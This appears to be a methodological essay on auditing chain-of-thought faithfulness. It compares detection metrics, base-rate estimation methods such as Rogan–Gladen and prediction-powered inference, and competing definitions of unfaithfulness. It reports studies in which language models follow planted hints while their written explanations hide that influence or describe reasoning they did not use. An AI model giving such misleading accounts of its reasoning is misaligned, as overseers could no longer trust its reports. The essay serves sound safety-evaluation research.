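Random guessing would score about 0.50. Paraphrasing did best, beating 0.50 by a statistically significant margin in five of eight measurements, but even its scores were low. No metric beat 0.50 significantly on multi-step reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with dots scored 0.824 with one model and 0.280 with the other on the same task, so a good result with one model is little reason to trust the metric with another. Scores were still inconsistent with larger models. For example, paraphrasing scored 0.936 on object counting and 0.396 on analogies with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

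These results depend on the edits having worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to the edited model than the other one. It nearly always was in fact-checking, but it was in fewer than half of the analogy pairs. The analogy results, including CC-SHAP's 0.939, are therefore weak evidence about the metrics.

The scoring rule also lowers the scores of metrics that give only two verdicts, because it counts a tie, where both explanations get the same verdict, as a failure. AUROC would count it as half a success. If the verdicts in a pair are independent, the score is sensitivity times specificity (g-mean squared), so a coin toss for each explanation would score 0.25. On fact-checking with Qwen, cutting the reasoning short scored 0.030 as a two-verdict metric and 0.752 as a continuous one. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that continuous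 metrics are more diagnostic, but some of this difference comes from how they count ties.

Even a perfect diagnosticity score wouldn't give an auditor a usable cut-off. Suppose a metric scores the faithful explanation of an easy question 0.3 and the unfaithful one 0.2, and scores those of a hard question 0.9 and 0.8. The faithful explanation scores higher in each pair, so the metric's diagnosticity is 1. But a cut-off of 0.5 would flag both explanations of the easy question and pass both explanations of the hard one, and no other cut-off gets all four right. Diagnosticity can rule out a metric that fails to tell matched explanations apart, but an auditor can't calculate a PPV from it.

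### Two tests that change places

Suppose one test catches most unfaithful explanations but also flags many faithful ones, while another misses half of the unfaithful ones but rarely flags a faithful one.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.745 |
| g-mean squared | 0.72 | 0.495 |
| PPV at a 2% base rate | 8% | 51% |
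| NPV at a 2% base rate | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| PPV at a 40% base rate | 75% | 97% |
| NPV at a 40% base rate | 92% | 75% |

Test A scores better on both summary measures. But if an auditor checks 10,000 explanations at a base rate of 2 percent, A produces 180 correct flags and 1,960 false ones, while B produces 100 correct flags and 98 false ones. If she has to investigate every flag, she will probably want B. At a base rate of 40 percent, an auditor who clears explanations for use would prefer A, because one in four of the explanations that B passes would be unfaithful, compared with one in thirteen for A.

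At every base rate, a flag from B is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than a flag from A, with a likelihood ratio of 50 against 4.5, and a pass from A is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a pass from B. But the base rate changes how many extra false flags A raises for each extra unfaithful explanation it catches. At 2 percent, A catches 80 more unfaithful explanations than B and raises 1,862 more false flags, so it is the better choice only if missing an unfaithful explanation is more than 23 times as bad as raising a false flag. At 40 percent, A catches 1,600 more unfaithful explanations and raises only 1,140 more false flags.

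Balanced accuracy implicitly settles this trade-off by giving a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. At a base rate of 2 percent, a point of sensitivity affects 2 explanations in 10,000, while a point of specificity affects 98. Ranking tests by balanced accuracy therefore treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a false flag. Some auditors may agree with that weighting, but they should know that using balanced accuracy commits them to it.

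When specificity is high, two tests can also have similar g-mean squared but very different PPVs. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a monitor's specificity was at or near 1 for every model, so the differences in g-mean squared came mostly from sensitivity. If a test has a sensitivity of 80 percent and the base rate is 2 percent, raising specificity from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the PPV from 62 to 94 percent, but g-mean squared only from 0.792 to 0.799.

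### What AUROC averages over

AUROC can't distinguish A from B if they are the same scored test at two cut-offs, because both then have the same AUROC. If they are different tests, the problem is that AUROC averages sensitivity over all false positive rates (1 − specificity) from 0 to 100 percent. It does so because it is the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off.

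If 2 percent of explanations are unfaithful and an auditor wants at least half of her flags to be right, she can't accept a false positive rate above about 2 percent, even if the test catches every unfaithful explanation. Higher rates are useless to her, but they supply nearly all of the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). However much two tests differ in the range she can use, that difference changes the gap between their AUROCs by no more than about 0.02. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* raises the same objection for bowel scans, where most specificity values never occur in practice. It adds that patients don't arrive at clinics in pairs, one with the disease and one without.

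How much this matters depends on whether the curves cross. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* describes two measures for locating the source of an abnormal heart rhythm. Both had an AUROC of 0.74, but one may be better at low false positive rates and the other at high ones. But *Benchmarking ECG FMs* (2025) found that AUROC ranked models that interpret heart recordings in the same order as specificity at 80 percent sensitivity. AUROC may therefore often pick the right test, though this agreement concerns one operating point. An auditor who expects few unfaithful explanations may have to accept a much lower sensitivity to keep false positives rare.

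### Reporting the curve or both error rates

Defenders of the view can accept all of this and keep their main point, because the PPVs and NPVs of tests A and B follow from their sensitivity and specificity once a user supplies a base rate. The information disappeared only when someone combined the two rates into one number. If researchers publish the whole ROC curve with the cut-offs marked, as *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information* recommends for medical tests, an auditor can find the part she needs. Failing that, they can report both error rates at a stated cut-off.

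*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) follows this practice for detectors of malicious instructions in prompts. Because harmless prompts dominate real traffic, it reports the detectors' sensitivity at false positive rates of 1, 5 and 10 percent alongside AUROC. Another option is partial AUROC, the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false positive rate. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* found in simulations that partial AUROC with a limit of 10 percent could distinguish classifiers that perform differently below that limit.

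Stating how the researchers chose the cut-off is just as important. Baygin and colleagues applied five rules for choosing one to the same scores, at a base rate of 10 percent. Sensitivity ranged from 78 to 95 percent, and precision from 70 down to 35 percent. The cut-off with the best F1 also had the highest total weighted error when a miss counted 20 times as much as a false flag.

This reply answers most of the objection, but when the base rate is low, an auditor still needs a precise estimate of specificity, which may require thousands of faithful explanations. The error rates must also hold for the explanations she is auditing, and Angdembay and colleagues found that metric-based detection fails where models answer wrongly. She also needs a base rate, which she can't get from the published error rates alone.

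## The view that the base rate can be estimated from the test results

On a third view, an auditor who has tested thousands of explanations can estimate the base rate from her own results. The share of explanations that a test flags rises with the share that are unfaithful, so the flagged share is evidence about the base rate. If she knows the test's sensitivity and specificity, she can correct the flagged share for the test's errors and obtain both the base rate and the PPV.

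### Correcting the apparent rate

The share of explanations that a test flags is called the apparent rate. It includes false flags and leaves out the unfaithful explanations that the test passed. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the corresponding share of positive medical results is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the necessary adjustment. It starts from the two sources of flags:

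apparent rate = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the base rate gives:

apparent rate = (1 − specificity) + base rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

base rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator is the apparent rate minus the share of explanations the test would flag if all of them were faithful. The denominator, Youden's index, is the rate at which the test flags unfaithful explanations minus the rate at which it flags faithful ones. If the index is zero, the apparent rate is the same whatever the base rate, so the correction is impossible. Once the auditor has the base rate, she can calculate the PPV with Bayes' theorem.

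Suppose a test with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags 12 percent of explanations. The table shows what follows at three values of specificity. For comparison, it also includes a population in which the test flags 50 percent. All figures are illustrative.

| Specificity | Base rate if 12% flagged | PPV | Base rate if 50% flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 5.6% | 37% | 58% | 93% |
| 0.90 | 2.9% | 19% | 57% | 91% |
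| 0.88 | 0% | 0% | 56% | 89% |

An error of two percentage points in specificity hardly matters when the test flags half of the explanations, but when it flags 12 percent, the same error can change the estimated share of correct flags from more than a third to zero. At a specificity of 0.88, the test would flag 12 percent of explanations even if none were unfaithful. At 0.87, the estimated base rate would be negative. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for disease surveys, warns that such a result is inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity.

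Errors in sensitivity matter much less here. With specificity at 0.90, raising sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.90 lowers the estimated base rate only from 3.3 to 2.5 percent, and the PPV stays at about 19 percent.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. The same asymmetry affects this estimate, because missed violations can lower the measured share by no more than the proportion missed, but false flags can multiply it many times over. If the true share is 0.1 percent, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of the flags false. The team therefore plans its human checks around items that don't break the rules. It normally reports the uncorrected share, and applies the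 correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of that share or when the labelling bias approaches the smallest change it wants to detect. In the example above, with a specificity of 0.90, the false positive rate is 83 percent of the apparent rate.

### Uncertainty from the calibration set

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. They come from a calibration set, a collection of explanations that have both a test verdict and a trusted label. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to carry this uncertainty into the final result. They studied language models that judge whether other models' answers are correct, but their formula works for any test with two verdicts. For a faithfulness test, the variance of the estimated base rate is approximately:

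[A(1 − A)/n + (1 − B)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/F + B² × Se(1 − Se)/U] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

A is the apparent rate among the n explanations tested, B is the estimated base rate, and Se and Sp are the estimated sensitivity and specificity. F and U are the numbers of faithful and unfaithful explanations in the calibration set. When the base rate is low, the factor B² makes the sensitivity term negligible, while (1 − B)² barely reduces the specificity term.

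Suppose the auditor measures the 12 percent apparent rate on 10,000 explanations and the specificity of 0.90 on a calibration set the size of FaithCoT-Bench, which has 794 faithful and 389 unfaithful explanations. Her 95 percent interval for the base rate then runs from 0 to 5.9 percent, and the PPV could be anything up to about 39 percent. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for 91 percent of the variance in her estimate of the base rate. Even if she tested an unlimited number of explanations, she would need about 6,800 labelled faithful explanations in the calibration set to estimate the base rate to within one percentage point.

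Lee and colleagues add minor adjustments for small samples and limit values to between 0 and 1. In simulations with 1,000 test cases and 200 labels, their 95 percent intervals contained the true rate close to 95 percent of the time, at every true rate from 0 to 100 percent. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of its values.

They also recommend choosing the mix of faithful and unfaithful explanations in the calibration set to minimise the variance of the estimate. In the running example, the formula gives about 25 faithful explanations for each unfaithful one. A researcher who builds a balanced calibration set would use half of the labels to estimate sensitivity, which barely affects the answer.

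If the labels come from the auditor's own population, she could ignore the test and count how many of the labelled explanations are unfaithful. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than counting, assuming unlimited test verdicts. For a test whose sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85 percent. If both are 90 percent, the base rate must also lie between 17 and 83 percent, and if both are 95 percent, between 6 and 94 percent. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, and none met the condition. A judge did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

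### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of labels from the auditor's own population and doesn't require her to estimate sensitivity or specificity. Experts label a random sample of the explanations, and she measures how far the test's flag rate in that sample exceeds the rate of unfaithfulness the experts found. She then subtracts this difference from the flag rate among the remaining explanations.

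Suppose experts find 15 unfaithful explanations in a sample of 500 (3.0 percent), while the test flags 62 (12.4 percent). The test overstates the rate in this sample by 9.4 percentage points. If it flags 12.0 percent of the explanations outside the sample, the estimated base rate for those explanations is 12.0 − 9.4 = 2.6 percent.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the experts' rate and uses the test only for a partial adjustment:

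base rate = rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate in the rest − flag rate in the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 gives the experts' count alone. The best value depends on how closely the verdicts follow the truth. For the running example it is about 0.18, which gives an estimate of 2.9 percent.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods mathematically. It proves that PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction for any imperfect test that is better than chance, and that PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance achievable in large samples. The next table uses the paper's formulas to give approximate 95 percent margins of error, in percentage points, for 500 random labels and 10,000 further verdicts from the test with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity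 of 0.90.

| Method | Base rate 2.9% | Base rate 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.9 | ±4.4 |
| PPI | ±2.8 | ±3.3 |
| Counting the labels alone | ±1.5 | ±4.1 |
| PPI++ | ±1.4 | ±3.0 |

At a base rate of 33 percent, the 10,000 verdicts help PPI++ about as much as nearly doubling the number of labels would. At 2.9 percent, the verdicts add very little because most flags are false. The other two methods do worse at that rate than an estimate from the labels alone, because they give the noisy flags too much weight.

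Chen and colleagues found the same ordering in real data. They took votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairs of models, gave each method the human votes for a random tenth of the comparisons, and used two OpenAI models as judges. The 90 percent intervals from the Rogan–Gladen correction were between 0.76 and 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes them almost useless. The PPI++ intervals were between 0.27 and 0.30 wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were so wide because the correction divides by Youden's index, which was only between 0.14 and 0.46 for these weak judges.

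Chen and colleagues also describe an equivalent method that estimates the two predictive values directly from the labelled sample. An auditor who wants only the PPV can use all her labels on flagged explanations. If experts checked 200 random flags and found 19 percent of them correct, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. The resulting range would be far narrower than the 0 to 39 percent she got by correcting the apparent rate with 1,183 labels from elsewhere.

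### Labels from another population

Unlike PPI, the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the labels come from a population with a different base rate, as long as sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations.

Suppose the auditor borrows labels from a benchmark with a base rate of 33 percent. The false flags and false passes there almost cancel out, so the test flags 33.1 percent and seems to overstate the rate by only 0.1 points. PPI would subtract this from her own apparent rate of 12 percent and give a base rate of 11.9 percent. The true figure is 2.9 percent, which the Rogan–Gladen correction would give. Lee and colleagues likewise found in simulations that changing only the share of correct answers in the calibration set biased PPI but not the Rogan–Gladen correction.

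The two papers therefore disagree mostly about where the labels come from. An auditor who has labels for a random sample of the explanations she is auditing should use PPI++. If her labels come from elsewhere, she has to use the Rogan–Gladen correction and rely on error rates measured on other explanations.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which correcting for judge error reversed the ranking of two small models, which two judges had graded on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a Youden's index of 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. When Fiedler used one calibration set for both models, the Rogan–Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with the other. Both intervals excluded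 zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14 or 15 points.

The estimate divides any mismatch in the error rates by Youden's index, so a weak test magnifies the mismatch. Switching to PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem if the labels are still borrowed. Fiedler showed that removing the bias then requires setting λ to 1 divided by Youden's index, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen correction. An auditor who compared two models' rates of unfaithful explanations this way might confidently rank them in the wrong order.

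### A gate that flagged nothing

The correction failed completely in one production system. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model judged each test conversation, and an automatic gate passed or failed it. The gate failed none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same batch. With an apparent rate of zero, the numerator of the correction is specificity − 1, so the estimated defect rate can only be zero or negative. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no reweighting of the results can recover the true rate when a gate fails no conversations.

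The cause was mostly how the gate was set up. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule, and never used the judge's quality scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate failed none. Its sensitivity to these defects was therefore essentially zero. If it also raised no false flags, its Youden's index was zero, and the correction becomes zero divided by zero.

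A test that flags nothing can still be informative if the auditor knows it is sensitive. Suppose a test passes all of 100 random explanations. The upper 95 percent limit on the apparent rate is about 3.7 percent. If the test's sensitivity is 0.80, the base rate is at most about 4.6 percent, but if its sensitivity is only 0.10, the limit is 37 percent. A judge that reads only the text could have a sensitivity near zero for rationalisations that look like genuine reasoning. Its clean results would then be no evidence of how common those rationalisations are, and the auditor could discover the low sensitivity only by labelling some explanations in another way.

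### Estimating the base rate without labels

Trusted labels are hard to get for explanations. Researchers can try to do without them by running several tests on the same explanations and fitting a latent class model, which treats the true status of each explanation as a hidden variable. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) sets out a standard version for language-model judges, with one base rate and a sensitivity and specificity for each judge. The key assumption is conditional independence, which means that among explanations with the same true status, knowing one judge's verdict doesn't help predict another's. Under this assumption, if two judges agree more often than chance would predict, the hidden status must be the reason.

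Two tests produce four combinations of verdicts, whose shares add up to 1, so they give only three independent numbers for five unknowns (the base rate, two sensitivities and two specificities). In 1980, Hui and Walter proposed using both tests in two populations that have different base rates but the same error rates, which gives six numbers for six unknowns. Three tests in a single population also suffice, because they give seven numbers for seven unknowns.

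Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the equations for three tests. Let B be the base rate, v = B(1 − B), and J1, J2 and J3 the tests' Youden's indices. If conditional independence holds, the covariance between the verdicts of tests 1 and 2 is v × J1 × J2, and the other two pairs follow the same pattern. For all three tests together, the average product of the verdicts' deviations from their means is:

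T = v × (1 − 2B) × J1 × J2 × J3

Dividing T² by the product of the three covariances cancels the indices and leaves (1 − 2B)² / v, which equals 1/v − 4. If this ratio is 2.25, then v is 0.16 and the base rate is either 20 or 80 percent. If all three tests are better than chance and T is positive, the auditor can conclude without any labels that the base rate is 20 percent.

Estimating the base rate from test results fails when the tests err on the same cases. For example, if every explanation in a population is faithful and 30 percent are long, three judges might each flag 80 percent of the long explanations and 10 percent of the short ones as unfaithful, with independent verdicts within each group. A latent class model will fit these verdicts perfectly, with a base rate of 30 percent, a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. But 30 percent is the share of long explanations,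 the true base rate is zero, and no one could detect the error from the verdicts alone.

Faithfulness tests are likely to share errors. Tests that alter the written reasoning can all wrongly flag an explanation as unfaithful when the model re-derives its answer. Language-model judges may also err together because they share training data, model families and later training, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested for this on 1,000 items with human labels. It measured each judge's errors at three levels of difficulty, simulated judges that made those errors independently, and compared the accuracy of their majority vote with that of the real panel. It found that the nine judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

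In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the dependence between three judges increased. In one of their examples, the method estimated a rate of 50.2 percent when the true rate was 52.5 percent. Errors of this size may be tolerable when the true rate is near half, but 3.4 points is more than the base rate in the running example.

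If the auditor drops the independence assumption, she can learn nothing about the base rate from the verdicts. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) gives a short proof. If every combination of verdicts is as common among unfaithful explanations as among faithful ones, the verdicts look the same at any base rate from 0 to 100 percent. Assuming that unfaithful explanations receive at least as many flags as faithful ones doesn't help, because the two could still receive equally many.

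Minimum values for sensitivity and specificity do narrow the range, even if the auditor doesn't know the exact figures:

(apparent rate + minimum specificity − 1) / minimum specificity ≤ base rate ≤ apparent rate / minimum sensitivity

If a test flags 12 percent of explanations, and the auditor knows only that its sensitivity is at least 0.80 and its specificity at least 0.90, the base rate could be anywhere from 2.2 to 15 percent and the PPV anywhere from 19 to 100 percent. The low figures apply if the test catches every unfaithful explanation but wrongly flags a tenth of the faithful ones. The high figures apply if it catches 80 percent of the unfaithful explanations and flags no faithful ones.

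This method also needs labelled data, because the minimum values have to come from it. Ameur and colleagues recommend a random human audit as the default, with a panel of judges used only to check how much the answer depends on the assumptions. In their simulations, auditing 10 percent of cases kept the average error below one percentage point, however strongly the judges' errors were related. The simulated human labels were always correct, but people auditing explanations would first have to agree on what counts as unfaithful.

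## The view that there is no single base rate of unfaithfulness

This fourth view challenges the other three, which all treat the base rate as one unknown number. The claim that 10 percent of a model's explanations are unfaithful is definite only if it specifies a definition of unfaithfulness, a population of explanations, and a classifier, meaning the person or program that labels each explanation faithful or unfaithful. Until researchers agree on the definition, population, and classifier, they have no single base rate to estimate.

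In principle, the rate of unfaithfulness depends only on the definition and the population, and the classifier just measures it. In practice, researchers have no record of a model's real reasoning to check a classifier against, so the classifier's own standard serves as the definition. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) calls existing faithfulness metrics proxies because this record is missing, and recommends using several of them.

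### Three rates for the same explanations

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases with a text hint, the model switched to the hinted answer. For a companion paper, Young ran three classifiers on the explanations from these cases:

- A keyword detector looks for 38 text patterns, such as "professor suggested", and passes any explanation that matches one. It rated 74.4 percent of the explanations faithful.
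- A pipeline passes the same matches and sends the remaining explanations to three language models, which vote on whether the answer depends on the hint. It rated 82.6 percent faithful.
- Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, judges every explanation by whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. It rated 69.7 percent faithful.

The base rate of unfaithfulness is therefore 25.6, 17.4 or 30.3 percent. The first figure is doubtful, because it means the keyword detector passed 74.4 percent, while Young's breakdown by type of hint implies 81.9 percent. The other two figures match their breakdowns.

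In one common pattern, a model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also arrives at B. The keyword detector passes this explanation because it mentions the professor. Sonnet fails it because the text presents the professor's opinion as incidental. Young finds both readings defensible. But the model gave a different answer without the hint and switched to the wrong answer that the hint named. Unless the switch was a coincidence, an explanation that claims independent analysis misstates what produced the answer, and Sonnet's verdict is the better one.

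The gap between the pipeline and Sonnet depends heavily on the type of hint.

| Hint | Cases | Unfaithful (pipeline) | Unfaithful (Sonnet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert believes the answer is B | 2,034 | 2.8% | 46.1% |
| The model chose B in an earlier conversation | 650 | 31.4% | 64.5% |
| Data tags in the prompt give B as the answer | 1,531 | 39.6% | 30.1% |
| The automatic grader expects B | 2,829 | 19.4% | 22.3% |
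| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed B | 3,232 | 11.6% | 20.6% |

For the expert hint, the earlier illustrative test (80 percent sensitivity, 90 percent specificity) would have a PPV of 18 percent at the pipeline's base rate and 87 percent at Sonnet's. This comparison holds the test's error rates fixed, but they also depend on the definition of unfaithfulness. If we treat Sonnet's verdicts on all 10,276 explanations as the truth, the pipeline has a sensitivity of 34 percent and a PPV of 60 percent. If we treat the pipeline's verdicts as the truth instead, the two figures swap, giving Sonnet a sensitivity of 60 percent and a PPV of 34 percent.

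Young attributes the gap to a difference between two concepts, mentioning the hint and depending on it, rather than to measurement error. The expert hint fits this account, since the pipeline passed 883 explanations that Sonnet failed, while Sonnet passed only two that the pipeline failed. But in *Lie to Me*, Young reports that the three voting models and Sonnet received the same instruction, to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. Sonnet still passed 722 of the 1,791 explanations that the voting models had failed. Giving judges the same definition evidently does not ensure that they find the same rate, and Young had no human labels to show which judge applied the definition correctly.

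The choice of classifier also changes which models look most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the pipeline, which classifies 98.9 percent of its explanations as faithful, but seventh under Sonnet, which classifies 68.3 percent as faithful. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95 percent interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable, which is true only near the top and bottom. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale ranks in the top two under both classifiers, and Seed-1.6-Flash ranks last under both.

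Even with Sonnet as the only judge, faithfulness rates range from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. At these rates, the illustrative test's flags would be right 92 percent of the time for Seed and 47 percent for DeepSeek.

The rate also depends on which text counts as the explanation. These models write a reasoning trace and then a final answer for the user. In a rougher keyword search, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the traces but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Two auditors examining the same runs could therefore report opposite results if one read the traces and the other read only the answers.

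### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object to the definition of unfaithfulness behind hint tests. A language model computes with many components in parallel, while an explanation is a single sequence of words, so the explanation has to leave things out. An incomplete explanation may still accurately describe part of the model's reasoning.

To test this, they took explanations that a hint test had flagged and ran two other tests on them. Both tests pass an explanation if the answer changes. One replaces the chain of thought with three dots, and the other is the unlearning test by Tutek and colleagues. They used three small models, three question sets and three hints: a professor's opinion, data tags containing the answer, and black squares marking the suggested option. They also ran the three-dots test on two larger models with two of the question sets. The table shows their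 results added up over all questions and hints.

| Model | Flagged by the hint test | Passed by the three-dots test | Passed by the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4,570 | 1,108 of 4,570 (24%) | 809 of 3,155 (26%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 745 | 302 of 745 (41%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,503 | 132 of 273 (48%) | 94 of 122 (77%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 890 | 32 of 890 (4%) | not run |
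| Qwen-3-32B | 593 | 151 of 587 (26%) | not run |

Zaman and Srivastava emphasise that other tests pass more than half of the flagged explanations for some models. In these totals, only the unlearning test does so, and only for the two small Llama models. It could assess only 122 of Llama-3-8B's 2,503 flagged explanations, partly because many were empty and partly because the test requires the model to give the same answer without a chain of thought. For the largest model, the three-dots test also failed nearly all of the flagged explanations.

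The tests also measure different things. If removing the chain of thought changes the answer, the model was using the chain, but the chain may still conceal the hint. The disagreement is therefore better evidence that "unfaithful" has several meanings than that hint tests give false positives.

The judge in their hint test was also weak. It agreed with human annotators 80 percent of the time, but its precision in finding acknowledgements of the hint was 36 percent and its recall 31 percent. These figures imply that 16 of the 100 annotated explanations acknowledged the hint and that the judge found five of them. Labelling all 100 as not acknowledging the hint would have been correct 84 times. Some explanations in the table may therefore have acknowledged the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the analysis on explanations that contained no hint-related words and found the same overall pattern.

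### More samples and causal mediation

Zaman and Srivastava reason that if explanations omit the hint only because they are short summaries, further attempts should sometimes include it. They sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k hint-following responses would acknowledge the hint. With the professor hint and k = 16, this chance was close to 90 percent for Gemma and below 50 percent for the other two small models. With the other hints, it hardly rose as k increased.

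Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness, but repeated sampling could also produce it. If each response independently acknowledges the hint with probability p, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in k responses is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 13 percent and k = 16, that is 89 percent. For p = 0.1 percent, it is 1.6 percent, which would look like a flat curve. They concede that the measure can't distinguish incomplete explanations from occasional faithful ones in an individual case. They argue that occasional faithfulness would produce similar growth for every hint, but the formula gives very different curves if p differs between hints. An acknowledgement in another response also doesn't help an auditor who has only one explanation.

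Their mediation experiment is more informative. It separates the effect that a hint has directly on the answer from the effect that passes through the chain of thought. Suppose the hint names B. The "plain chain" is what the model writes without the hint, and the "hinted chain" is what it writes with the hint. They selected hinted chains that don't mention the hint and calculated:

direct effect = P(B given hinted question and plain chain) − P(B given plain question and plain chain)

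indirect effect = P(B given plain question and hinted chain) − P(B given plain question and plain chain)

Suppose the model gives B a probability of 10 percent with the plain question and plain chain. If adding the hint to the question while keeping the plain chain raises this to 30 percent, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If replacing only the chain raises it to 35 percent, the indirect effect is 25 points.

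With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed significantly from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. It was larger than the direct effect on two of the sets for Llama-3-8B, but smaller on two for Gemma. With the data tags, which give the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger. But the chains Qwen-3-32B wrote after seeing the data tags made the hinted answer less likely.

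These results are good evidence against the claim that such explanations are purely post hoc. But a chain of thought can transmit a hint's influence by containing a bad argument for the hinted answer. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, a model that had seen a hint treated an "electrical path" as a physical path that must be free of obstructions. A reader would see a mistake about electricity and have no reason to suspect a hint. The mediation experiment shows that the model used its written reasoning, but not that it disclosed the hint's influence on that reasoning.

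### When an omission misleads

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) defend the stricter definition in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They accept that an explanation need not report every computation, but they require it to disclose every critical cause of the answer. Causal influence alone is not enough for them. They describe a trigonometry problem whose prompt included the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach 4. Barez and colleagues call such omissions "actively misleading" because the text describes a process that didn't determine the answer.

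Barez and colleagues treat unreported shortcuts more leniently, saying they make an explanation "lossy, not false". When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it partly relied on something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. This description seems to be false as well as incomplete. Even researchers who consider the distinction between incomplete and misleading explanations important evidently find it hard to draw.

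*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers another definition, which requires the prompt to influence the answer through the chain of thought. An explanation that carried all of a hint's effect on the answer without mentioning the hint would apparently meet this definition but not the one Barez and colleagues use.

In reply to Zaman and Srivastava, Barez and colleagues say that even if hint tests overstate unfaithfulness, any notable amount of it is dangerous. That may justify caution, but an auditor can't use it to estimate how many of her flags are false. A better argument is that leaving out a decisive hint misleads the reader. Someone who reads a derivation of B will normally conclude that the question itself led the model to B, and that the model would have chosen B if nobody had suggested it. If the hint was decisive, this conclusion is false even if the model used every step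 of the derivation. Leaving out an influence that didn't change the answer would do much less harm.

The incompleteness objection therefore fails for decisive cues, at least when the reader wants to know whether the answer would be the same without them. It is still a strong objection to a test that flags every omitted influence. Hint tests don't have this problem, except when the answer switched by chance.

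### One explanation in many populations

Even if the auditor settles on Sonnet's standard, she still has to choose a population. If the explanation she is checking came from Qwen3.5-27B after an expert hint, it belongs to at least four populations that Young measured. The predictive values below assume that the illustrative test has the same error rates in all of them.

| Population | Base rate | PPV | NPV |
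|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,276 explanations | 30.3% | 78% | 91% |
| Explanations by Qwen3.5-27B | 31.7% | 79% | 91% |
| Explanations after an expert hint | 46.1% | 87% | 84% |
| Explanations by Qwen3.5-27B after an expert hint | 75.8% | 96% | 59% |

The same explanation, with the same passing verdict, has a 9 percent chance of being unfaithful in the first row and a 41 percent chance in the last. Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which of these base rates to use.

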